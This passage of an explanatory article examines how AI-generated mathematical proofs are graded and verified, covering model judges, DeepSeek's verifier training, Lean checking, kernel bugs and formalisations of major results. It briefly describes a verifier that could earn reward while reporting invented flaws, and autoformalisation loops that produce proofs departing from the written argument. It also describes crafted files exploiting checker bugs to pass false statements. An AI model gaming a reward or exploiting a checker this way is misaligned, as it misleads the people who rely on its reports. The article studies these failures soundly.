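A third study found a smaller gap for some models. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 expert graders mark 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems, written by six models. The graders had taken part in the IMO or reached the last stage of selection for it. One part of the corpus uses 112 problems from recent contests that normally mark only the final answer. The researchers kept the solutions with the right answer and had the graders check whether the proof was also valid. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and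 o3 had similar scores when only the answer counted. Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 8% but lowered o3's by almost 30%, and o3 had a correct proof for 59.5% of its answers. Invalid proofs were more common on harder problems, and most common in geometry.

The share of correct answers with sound reasoning can be below a tenth or above nine tenths. Part of the difference comes from how easy the answers are to guess. The best constant in a symmetrical inequality is easy to guess, and a relation problem has only six options. Grading standards also differ. Dekoninck and colleagues told their graders which omissions a correct proof could contain, so that they wouldn't mark too strictly, while one of IneqMath's judges checked specifically for omissions. A correct answer is better evidence of sound reasoning when it is hard to guess, but none of these studies supports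 treating answer accuracy and soundness of reasoning as the same measurement.

### Olympiad results in 2025 and 2026

Many olympiad problems ask for a proof of a given statement, so there is no final answer to match and somebody has to read the argument. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave several models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release, and human experts marked the proofs (*Proof or Bluff?*, 2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25%, and every other model scored below 5%. Some of the same models had done very well on contests that mark only final answers.

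Those scores are now out of date. At the IMO that July, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, and the contest's organisers marked its proofs. OpenAI announced the same score for a model of its own, but three former medallists recruited by the company marked that model's proofs.

In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their systems had scored a perfect 42 on the mathematics olympiad. Only seven of the 666 students had perfect scores. Companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam and had to submit solutions by a deadline, according to an AFP report in HotNews.ro's *Două modele AI au obținut 100% la cel mai prestigios concurs* (2026). Xiaohongshu says the organisers marked its model's proofs. It also says the rules barred people from giving hints, editing answers or choosing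 between several solutions, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) reports.

The reports of official marking come from the companies, which have not published enough detail for outsiders to compare computing resources or numbers of attempts. But if the companies misreported the marks, the organisers could contradict them.

Four more perfect scores rest on weaker evidence. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, announced them for systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI after running the test himself. Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) reports that the graders were AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude. The four systems may well have solved all six problems, but a system that solved five and wrote a persuasive but flawed proof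 of the sixth could have received the same score. The likelihood of this depends on how often a model judge accepts a flawed proof.

### How people and models grade a proof

Human grading is the usual standard for comparison, although it has errors of its own. The graders for the Open Proof Corpus saw the problem, the official solution if there was one, and a proof without the name of the model that wrote it. They marked the proof correct or incorrect and gave a reason. Two people graded about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. If each grader is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

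0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p ≈ 5%. Most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error. If graders tend to overlook the same errors, the real rate is higher, because two graders who miss the same error count as agreeing.

The cheapest substitute for human grading is a single model judge that reads the whole proof and gives one verdict. Dekoninck and colleagues tried several such judges on 292 proofs from the corpus. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% by majority vote over five attempts, about as often as two people agree. But only 36% of these proofs were correct, so a judge that rejected every proof would have agreed with the human verdict 64% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1 did (61.4%).

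Three other results suggest caution about the best judges. Most of these problems came from school-level contests. On 560 proofs from the Putnam, a contest for university students, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 83.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 85.4% to 70.9%. Three of the four models that judged their own proofs were least accurate on those proofs. The accuracy of o3 was 76.9% on its own proofs and at least 84.8% on those of each other model. Showing the judges the official solution changed their accuracy by less than five percentage points in either direction. A judge can check an answer such as "π/4" against a reference answer, but still has to look for mistakes in a proof that differs from the reference proof.

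A judge can also overlook a gap in a proof by filling it in. *LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark for logical reasoning, describes a solution in which QwQ-32B had to show that something was "controlled". The model cited the facts that it was operational and a dispenser, but left out the rule that operational dispensers are controlled. A formal checker rejected the step because the conclusion doesn't follow without the rule. The model judges accepted it, perhaps because they supplied the rule themselves. The conclusion was true, so the omission didn't matter to anyone who cared only about the result. But a judge that fills gaps in this way can't be relied on to detect when the missing rule is false.

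Sheng and colleagues compared a single judge with their set of separate judges on 80 solutions to IneqMath's development problems, which people had labelled. The single judge was a model prompted to check the final answer and all four kinds of flaw together, and its verdicts agreed poorly with the human labels. The separate judges each made one of these checks, with their own instructions and examples, and had an average F1 score of 0.93. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which is 1 when both are perfect.) The judges for missing steps and for rounded decimals each scored 0.96, and the one for generalising from examples scored 0.91.

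The arithmetic judge was the weakest, with an F1 of 0.80, even though it worked partly like a verifier. It extracted the calculations from the text, turned them into Python code and ran it. Its recall was 0.98, but its precision was only 0.68.

The comparison favours separate judges, but they may do worse on the test problems, because the development problems included ones that experts had found too easy for the test set. Separate judges also check only for the flaws assigned to them. Guo and colleagues' graders had a category for circular reasoning, in which a proof assumes what it is meant to prove, but none of IneqMath's four judges was designed to check for it.

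Guo and colleagues divided the work by step instead. Their system, ParaStepVerifier, uses a model to check each step of a solution in turn, judging whether it follows from the problem and the steps before it. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, the F1 score for spotting flawed solutions rose from 75.9% to 83.4%. Narrower questions seem to help, whether each covers one kind of error or one step.

### Judges that accept proofs of false statements

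*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of model judges on university mathematics. It has 272 problems from ten fields, at late undergraduate and early graduate level. Five models wrote proofs, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading them on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven model judges then graded the same proofs. A score of 0.9 or more counts as a pass and means the proof has at most a small oversight.

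Gonzalez and colleagues report each judge's false-positive rate, F, which they call the "leniency rate". It is the share of proofs the judge passed among those the experts failed. For DeepSeek-V3 they also report that it failed 12.3% of good proofs, so its true-positive rate, T, is 87.7%. For the other two judges in the table, T follows from F, the judge's overall pass rate and the experts' pass rate of 67.7%.

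| Judge | Pass rate | T | F | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 91% | 38.0% | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 88% | 39.6% | 0.48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 98% | 74.8% | 0.23 |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is the closest to the experts', partly because its errors cancel, like the two mistakes about the hotel stay. About 8% of all the proofs were good ones that it failed, and about 13% were flawed ones that it passed, so its pass rate was less than 5 points too high. GPT-5.2 Pro judged individual proofs better, matching the experts' verdicts about 82% of the time, close to GPT-5's 83.6% on the Putnam proofs. The two studies report similar numbers on university mathematics, although Dekoninck and colleagues describe model judges as reaching human level and Gonzalez and colleagues stress their failures.

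Some of the leniency is in borderline cases. For example, a proof that the experts scored 0.75 and the judge scored 0.9 counts as a flawed proof that the judge accepted. Other cases in QEDBench are not borderline at all.

One algebra problem asked for a proof of a false statement. Some models "proved" it by claiming that polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, a system in which every ideal has a single generator. They don't, because the ideal generated by x and y has no single generator. The human experts gave these proofs 0. Nearly all of the model judges gave them 0.9, and GPT-5.2 Pro called the argument mathematically sound.

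Another problem was about finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network. Solvers had to prove that the solution is unique if and only if two conditions hold, but one of the conditions isn't necessary. Some solvers noticed this and gave a valid counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 marked the counterexample as valid but gave the answer only 0.75, a fail, because it didn't prove the statement as written. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview gave 0.9, on the grounds that the problem had probably called for a proof of the equivalence.

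Each of these cases involves only one problem, so they can't show how often judges do this. They do suggest that a judge may assume the statement is true and check only whether the text looks like a proof. That would be reasonable when marking homework, but not when a researcher wants to know whether a new conjecture is true. People can do this too. For a problem about a type of Venn diagram, one expert gave a construction 0.75 while noting that a known result indicates it can't exist.

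Some solutions contained only the problem statement and an error message, because the solving model had returned no text. GPT-5.2 Pro gave some of these partial credit of 0.25 or even 0.5, for including the problem and for formatting. These scores don't affect the pass rates, but they would raise an average.

Better instructions may not be enough to correct a judge's standards. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric, which penalised proofs for using advanced theorems without deriving them. The correlation between its scores and the experts' barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts had graded with the original rubric, so a judge that followed the stricter one might also have agreed with them less. But the judges' average scores for each solving model fell only slightly, by about 0.03 for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 0.02 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests they hardly enforced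 the new rule.

### Training a judge to report real flaws

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to improve the judge by training it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the result. The paper calls the judge a verifier, but it reads a proof without a reference solution. It writes an analysis listing any flaws, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omitted details, or 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

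To train the verifier, the researchers collected about 17,500 contest problems that require proofs, had a model write solutions, and had mathematical experts score a sample of the solutions. The verifier's reward for its score was 1 − |s − s′|, where s was the expert's score and s′ the verifier's, so the reward was higher when the two scores were closer.

A verifier can earn this reward without identifying the actual errors in a solution. Suppose an expert gives the hotel solution 0 because it mishandles the leap year and counts the day of departure. A verifier that also gives 0, but reports an addition error that isn't there, earns the full reward of 1. It has learned to detect that something is wrong but not what, and its analysis would mislead anyone who tried to correct the solution.

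The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, which takes the problem, the proof and the verifier's analysis as input. It checks whether the flaws described in the analysis exist and whether they justify the score. The researchers trained it on analyses that experts had rated by the same criteria. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so that an analysis with an invented flaw received little reward even when its score was right. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier also produced those ratings, so the improvement partly reflects how well the verifier learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

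The second model adds a check on the reasons for a verdict. Its job is easier than the verifier's, because finding the one bad step in a ten-page proof means checking all of it, while checking a claim that the third line gives February the wrong number of days only requires reading that line.

DeepSeek used this difference to label new proofs with less human work. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks the analyses that report a flaw. If it confirms enough of them, the proof receives the lowest score they support. If it confirms no flaws, the proof receives 1. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

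Running the verifier several times helps if it sometimes detects a flaw. If it has a 30% chance of finding a particular error on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, eight attempts will find it 94% of the time. But if the verifier never detects that kind of error, eight attempts are no better than one. The meta-verifier examines only the flaws that the verifier reports, so it won't catch the error either, and the proof will receive a score of 1.

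The procedure therefore still depends on human grading. Experts provided the scores used to train the verifier to recognise a complete proof and the ratings used to train the meta-verifier to recognise a real flaw. The researchers also compared the automatic labels with expert judgement and reported good agreement. If the experts overlooked a type of error in the original proofs, both models may have learned to accept it, and only a person who recognised the error or a proof checker such as Lean would reveal it.

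## What does a machine-checked proof guarantee?

In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, twelve referees worked on the proof for four years and said they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales then started a project to have a computer check every step. The project ended in 2014 and required about 20 years of human work, according to The Indian Express.

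AI systems now do this work much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude had written a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long and follows a simplified version of the one Andrew Wiles published in 1995. Using an AI system to translate ordinary mathematical text into a checkable language is called *autoformalisation*.

### How Lean checks a proof

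Claude used the language Lean. In Lean, the formal statement that two even numbers have an even sum is roughly "for all m and n, if m is even and n is even, then m + n is even". Mathlib, the library of definitions and theorems that Lean users share, defines a number as even if it equals r + r for some r.

Programming languages use *types* to record what kind of value a piece of code produces, such as a whole number or a piece of text. Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type and a proof of it as a program of that type, called a *proof term*. For the statement that the sum of two even numbers m and n is even, the proof term takes a number a for which m = a + a and a number b for which n = b + b. It returns a + b, along with a proof that m + n = (a + b) + (a + b). If it returned a + b + 1 instead, its type would not match the statement and Lean would reject it.

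People and models usually write short commands, such as "simplify this expression", instead of a full proof term. A large part of Lean called the elaborator turns these commands into a proof term, and a much smaller part, the *kernel*, then checks that term step by step. Most bugs in the elaborator therefore do no harm, because the kernel should reject a faulty proof term.

Every proof also rests on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Mathlib uses three. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof choose an element from any collection known to be nonempty. The third makes related objects equal when a proof groups them together. A Lean file can add more axioms, including the theorem it is supposed to prove. It can also contain "sorry", a placeholder that Lean accepts in place of any missing proof. A reader can have Lean list everything a theorem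 assumes, including added axioms and any use of "sorry". noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns of another shortcut, a command that hands part of the checking to Lean's compiler. The reader then has to trust much more code than the kernel alone.

If Lean accepts a proof with only the three standard axioms and no placeholders, the formal statement follows from those axioms, as long as the checker works properly. We learn much less from a rejection, because Lean rejects a proof that skips an easy step, even if the statement is true and any mathematician could fill the gap.

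Even when Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement may not mean what its author intended, the written paper may not contain the argument that Lean checked, or the checker may have a bug.

### Does the formal statement mean what was intended?

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example of a translation that changes the meaning of a text. In the example, a textbook defines n as the least natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. It then defines r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

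The n in the textbook's remark doesn't exist, because x = n and y = 0 always solve the equation. But a Lean function has to return a value for every input, and Mathlib's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets n = 0 and r = 1, which reduces the remark to 4 = 4. Lean correctly accepts this statement, but it is a different claim from the one in the book.

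This risk is small for a famous theorem with a short statement that many experts have read. The Riemann Hypothesis is about the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals 0) are closely related to the distribution of prime numbers. Mathlib's version is one line of code: for every complex number s, if zeta(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of the negative even numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. This line expresses the hypothesis correctly only if Mathlib's definition of zeta is correct. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the formalisation of the theory of this function and related ones, including a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been hard to prove with badly wrong definitions.

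The risk is greater when an AI system translates a whole book, because it also has to translate the definitions. Bastounis and colleagues discuss a project from spring 2026 in which Meta said it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations (definitions and theorems). Meta said that 56% of the target statements in one book were formalised, but a Lean user who looked at the code couldn't find one without a fatal error. Another found that the system had proved only the parts of an algebraic geometry book that were already in Mathlib. These are comments on individual books, so they don't give an error rate for all 26. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful mainly by asking other AI systems, so it relied largely on their judgement to decide whether Lean was verifying the right statements.

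Translations are also getting too long for people to compare with the originals. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company Axiom Math translated the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry, from about 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. Lean checks the proofs, so nobody has to read every line, but somebody still has to compare the definitions and theorem statements with the book.

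### Does the paper contain the proof that Lean checked?

Even when the formal statement is right, Lean may have checked a different argument from the one in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues show this with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 and the claim that p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. The claim is true, but they wrote a false proof of it:

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² ≥ 0, since both factors are nonnegative when x ≥ −1.

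The factorisation is wrong. At x = 0, the polynomial equals 1, but the right-hand side equals −1. The reason given is wrong as well, because x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. In the correct factorisation, the other factor is squared:

p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1)

Here (x − 1)² is never negative, and x + 1 is nonnegative when x ≥ −1, so the claim follows.

When asked to translate the false proof into one that Lean would accept, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the supposed translation might conclude that the original proof was right.

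The same thing can happen when the original proof is correct. In another example, the claim is that if A is a symmetric matrix (one in which the entry in row i and column j equals the entry in row j and column i), then the diagonal entries of A² add up to at least zero. The written proof first changes the coordinates so that every entry of A off the diagonal is zero. GPT-6 Astra's Lean proof skipped this step and used the symmetry directly. Both arguments are valid, but Lean checked only the second.

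Bastounis and colleagues attribute these results to how autoformalisation usually works. The system starts with a formal statement and a written proof. It drafts Lean code and revises it until Lean accepts it as a proof of the statement. Nothing in this loop tests whether the code still follows the written proof, and if the written proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

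#### OpenAI's Navier-Stokes paper

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth must remain smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a paper describing a *blow-up*, a smooth flow that breaks down within a finite time. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the result concerns a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI also published Lean code, which it described as "formalizations of the results presented in" the paper.

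Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the paper with the code. One of their examples is Lemma 8.6. It concerns functions on a torus, which is a square whose opposite edges are joined, and an operator N that differentiates a function in the fixed direction (√2 − 1, 1). Given a function F whose average is zero, the lemma asks for the function N⁻¹F that gives F when N is applied to it, and bounds the size of its derivatives. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value that any derivative of G reaches, counting derivatives up to order r and G itself. The two bounds are:

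- in the paper, ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- in the Lean code, ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The constants C and K depend on m but not on F. To control m derivatives of the answer, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F and the code uses m + 5.

These numbers come from writing F as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k that is a pair of whole numbers (k₁, k₂). Applying N multiplies each wave by a number proportional to (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂, so undoing N means dividing by that number. It can be close to zero, but dividing by it enlarges a wave by at most a constant times 1 + |k|. Taking m derivatives enlarges the wave by a further factor of up to about |k|ᵐ. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as |k|⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾, so after the division and the m derivatives they still shrink at least as fast as |k|⁻³.

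The argument in the paper uses the sum of |k|⁻³ over all nonzero pairs k of whole numbers, which is finite because in two dimensions any power below −2 is enough. The Lean code uses the power −4 instead, so it needs one more derivative.

The paper's four-derivative bound is stronger than the bound in the Lean code, so the code doesn't establish it. The written argument for it is short and its exponents add up, so the lemma may well be right. But a mathematician who used the bound in other work would be relying on that argument alone.

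The second example comes from a proof that two solutions of a Navier-Stokes problem must be the same. One step limits the effect of the pressure difference between them. The paper's bound depends on a measure of the size of the velocity difference, while the bound in the code also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place. The argument has changed too, because the paper cites a known theorem about Riesz transforms (operators that help to recover the pressure from the velocity) and the code uses an easier result instead.

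Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, though not the one in the paper. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That is compatible with everything Bastounis and colleagues found, but it would mean that the paper still needs ordinary peer review, as they also conclude.

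Two examples can't show how much of the paper differs from the code, especially since Bastounis and colleagues chose them rather than sampling the paper's lemmas. They expect to find more mismatches. They also published conversations in which GPT-6 Astra, asked about each of these passages, found the discrepancy in just over three minutes. So models can help find such mismatches, which the researchers describe as delicate and very time-consuming to check by hand.

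### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about how difficult faithful translation can be. It builds on the example of the textbook's nonexistent number. In that example, it was easy to see that every equation had a solution, but this can be much harder to see for other equations.

A text can define a number using a polynomial with whole-number coefficients and ten or more variables, one of which is n. The number is the least natural number n for which no natural-number values of the other variables make the polynomial equal zero. The theorem states that no algorithm can determine, for every such polynomial, whether this number exists.

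The proof uses the *halting problem*, the problem of deciding whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for every program. Mathematicians later found a way to turn any program and any input n into an equation with nine unknowns that has a solution exactly when the program stops on that input. For such an equation, the number in the text exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input.

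Deciding whether a program runs forever on at least one input is harder than the halting problem. Suppose we had a device that could tell us whether any given program stops on any given input. We could ask it about input 0, then input 1, then input 2, and so on. If the program runs forever on one of them, we would eventually find out. But if it stops on all of them, the search would never end. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other method using the device would always work either. They then use more complicated definitions to build harder and harder versions of the problem, with no upper limit on the difficulty. They therefore describe faithful autoformalisation as "harder than any computational problem".

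The theorem rules out a translator that responds correctly to every text, either with a faithful translation or by refusing because the text has no meaning. It doesn't show that translators must often fail on the papers mathematicians write, where authors normally define a number only when they can show that it exists. The theorem also doesn't apply to a translator that can answer "I don't know", ask the author for a proof that the number exists, or state its existence as an assumption in the Lean code. The same limit applies to any person who follows a fixed procedure, yet people do translate mathematics into Lean successfully.

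The theorem also doesn't explain the mismatches in the Navier-Stokes code. Whether a lemma uses four derivatives or five is a decidable question, and GPT-6 Astra found the difference when asked. A better explanation is that the loop accepts any valid proof. Developers can change the loop, for example by adding a step that compares each lemma in the code with its counterpart in the paper. That comparison would depend on a person's or a model's reading, so it would be less certain than Lean's check of the proof.

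### What if the checker has a bug?

The kernel is small, but people wrote it and it has had bugs. In summer 2026, a bug in Lean's kernel briefly let through a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. No exception is known.

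On 28 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a bug in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. According to the release note, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), someone could deliberately construct a file that made the kernel accept any statement, including a false one. Comparator, a tool for checking that a Lean proof establishes the intended statement, did not protect against this.

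Users can guard against such bugs by running a second, independently written checker. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. One of these versions, nanoda, did not have the July bug but had a different one, and Kumar demonstrated a proof that exploited both.

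Using several checkers protects better against honest mistakes than against deliberate attacks. Suppose each of two checkers has a bug that one in 1,000 ordinary proofs would trigger by accident. If the bugs are unrelated, only about one proof in a million would trigger both. But someone who knows about both bugs can write a proof that triggers both every time. The risk from an AI system that searches for anything Lean will accept could fall somewhere between these two cases.

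The developers of nanoda had fixed its bug by the time of the July release, and Lean's developers urged users who might receive malicious proofs to update both programs. A larger release followed on 10 August. Its notes, *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), list fixes for five bugs that could have let the kernel accept a false statement, including the July bug. Two of these bugs affected people who used comparator without a second checker. People may have found several bugs in a few weeks partly because they were looking hard.

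### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no written proof. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on the Lean community blog, the Lean and Mathlib communities said they had "full confidence" in the proof.

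They based this on four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published eight days before the announcement. Is the formal statement correct? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a fault in Lean?

The first question was the easiest to answer because Alpöge had used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. To answer the second, dozens of people compiled the code and obtained identical files containing the complete proof.

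The third question matters because a reader can't search 17 million lines for a place where the code changes the meaning of a term. Members of the Lean community wrote a separate "challenge" file, which states the Riemann Hypothesis using only Mathlib. Two independent tools then compared this statement with the theorem that Alpöge's code proves, and the two matched. Lean users had recommended such files in an earlier discussion, to give everyone a clear target.

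To answer the fourth question, people ran several checkers on the exported proof, which contains only the finished proof terms, so any malicious code in Alpöge's original files could not interfere. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is consistent. This addresses the worry that Lean's logic might be flawed.

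*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the checks in detail. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. The checker nanoda accepted it in just under 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in a little over three. An older version of con-leche had returned no verdict because it didn't support one feature of the proof. On the evening of 20 November, Lean's kernel was still checking the exported proof, although it had already accepted every module separately. By the next day, the communities listed the kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export.

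Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose model helped find the proof. Readers don't have to rely on his word, though, because he published the files and commands, and anyone with a computer with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the main check.

These checks cover the formal statement and the checker about as thoroughly as anyone currently can. There is no paper yet, so the risk of a mismatch with one hasn't arisen. Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge has a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages, which he considers unreadable. He published a four-page statement about the method, but warned in a footnote that his account of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense". Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since published a draft explanation, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*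 (2026).

Any such explanation will need a separate check. Bastounis and colleagues warned in October that mathematicians might one day accept a wrong written proof of the Riemann Hypothesis because a Lean proof existed, and so misunderstand why the hypothesis is true. Much of a proof's value lies in ideas that others can use elsewhere, and the Lean check doesn't supply them.

The announcement also shows why the exact statement matters. Alpöge says his method also proves the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Sutherland points out that the checked theorem covers only Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions closely related to the zeta function. Some mathematicians use the same name for a conjecture about a much wider family, and this proof doesn't settle that conjecture.

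On 22 November, the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it will consider awarding the prize.

### Results without a complete check

Mathematicians have less evidence for many of OpenAI's other results. On 6 October 2026, the company released 722 AI-written manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on a construction from it. OpenAI also corrected several other manuscripts whose flaws had invalidated their claimed results, as 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports.

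OpenAI says it has formalised 300 of the remaining 719 main results in Lean, or about 42%. Mathematicians have to check the other 419 by reading the manuscripts, which has all the difficulties of grading informal proofs. Nobody has checked all 419, so we can't infer from the few corrections and withdrawals how many are wrong.

For the 300, there is strong evidence that the formal statements are true, but a reader still has to confirm that each one matches the claim in the manuscript. The written arguments could also contain sign errors. The false proof about the polynomial had a squared bracket in the wrong place, and the Lean version fixed it without anyone having to correct the text.

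There is even less evidence for OpenAI's result on Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between elementary particles. Another Millennium Prize problem asks for a proof that the theory is mathematically well defined and has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory exists. The same day, it announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about rotating a needle in as little space as possible, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, about how fast algorithms can be. It published the model's output for those two results but not the 1,147-page Yang-Mills proof.

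OpenAI gave that proof to a committee of five physicists, who say they want to be convinced it is correct before they release it. Checking it may be difficult. Twelve referees spent four years on the Kepler proof, which ran to hundreds of pages, and could not fully certify it. Until the committee releases the Yang-Mills proof, other mathematicians can't check the argument or even see the exact statement it is meant to prove.

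## How well do language models judge answers without a reference?

Lean can check only formal statements, and most questions people ask language models have neither a formal statement nor an answer key. Evaluators who have thousands of answers to such questions often use another language model to grade them.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) test model judges with a version of the following question. A business leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. It pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 a year later and another $9,000 at the end. What expense should its accounts show for 2023? The lease costs $21,000 over two years, or $10,500 a year, and it covers nine months of 2023, so the answer is $7,875. A tempting wrong answer is $3,000, the amount the business paid that year.

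An evaluator can have a language model act as the judge by giving it a prompt with the question, the answer and grading instructions. For a single rating, the judge labels the answer correct or incorrect, or gives it a score such as 7 out of 10. For a pairwise comparison, the prompt contains two answers and the judge chooses the better one. The judge usually writes some reasoning before its verdict, and a program then extracts the verdict from the text. Verdicts can change from one run to the next, so Krumdick and colleagues ran each judge five times and took the majority verdict.

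*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested ratings of single answers with 12 judges and 5,000 prompts. Without a reference, the scores bunched near the top of the scale, because most answers look good on their own. A pairwise comparison forces the judge to choose but doesn't show whether both answers are wrong.

The main argument for model judges is that they are cheap and usually agree with people. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) say that model judges can approach human levels of agreement and are orders of magnitude faster and cheaper than even non-expert human graders. Their paper, *Judge Reliability Harness*, describes a tool from the research organisation RAND for testing such judges. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked several models for 5,003 verdicts each. Their reported costs imply a total of about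 $2 for GPT-5.6 Luna and $20 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and each model took about a quarter of an hour. By comparison, the finance professionals who worked with Krumdick and colleagues needed about an hour to write and verify each question and its answer.

In the most often quoted result, from 2023, strong judge models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) recounts. But a preference can reflect tone, layout or length as well as correctness, and some chat requests, such as one for a travel blog about Hawaii, have no correct answer.

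Even when one answer in each pair is right and the other wrong, judges that agree equally often with people's preferences can differ widely in how often they pick the right answer. Suppose people compare 100 such pairs and prefer the right answer in 70, and a judge makes the same choice as people in 80. The judge is right on 90 pairs if people chose wrongly in all 20 disagreements, but on only 50, no better than chance, if people chose correctly in all 20.

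### Questions the judge can't answer

To measure how accurately models judge correctness, Krumdick and colleagues collected 1,200 responses from six models, 960 to the finance questions and 240 to mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing benchmark. Three people labelled each response using a correct reference answer, with instructions to fail any response that was wrong in any part. The researchers dropped the 14% of cases with no clear verdict, then had five of the six models act as judges.

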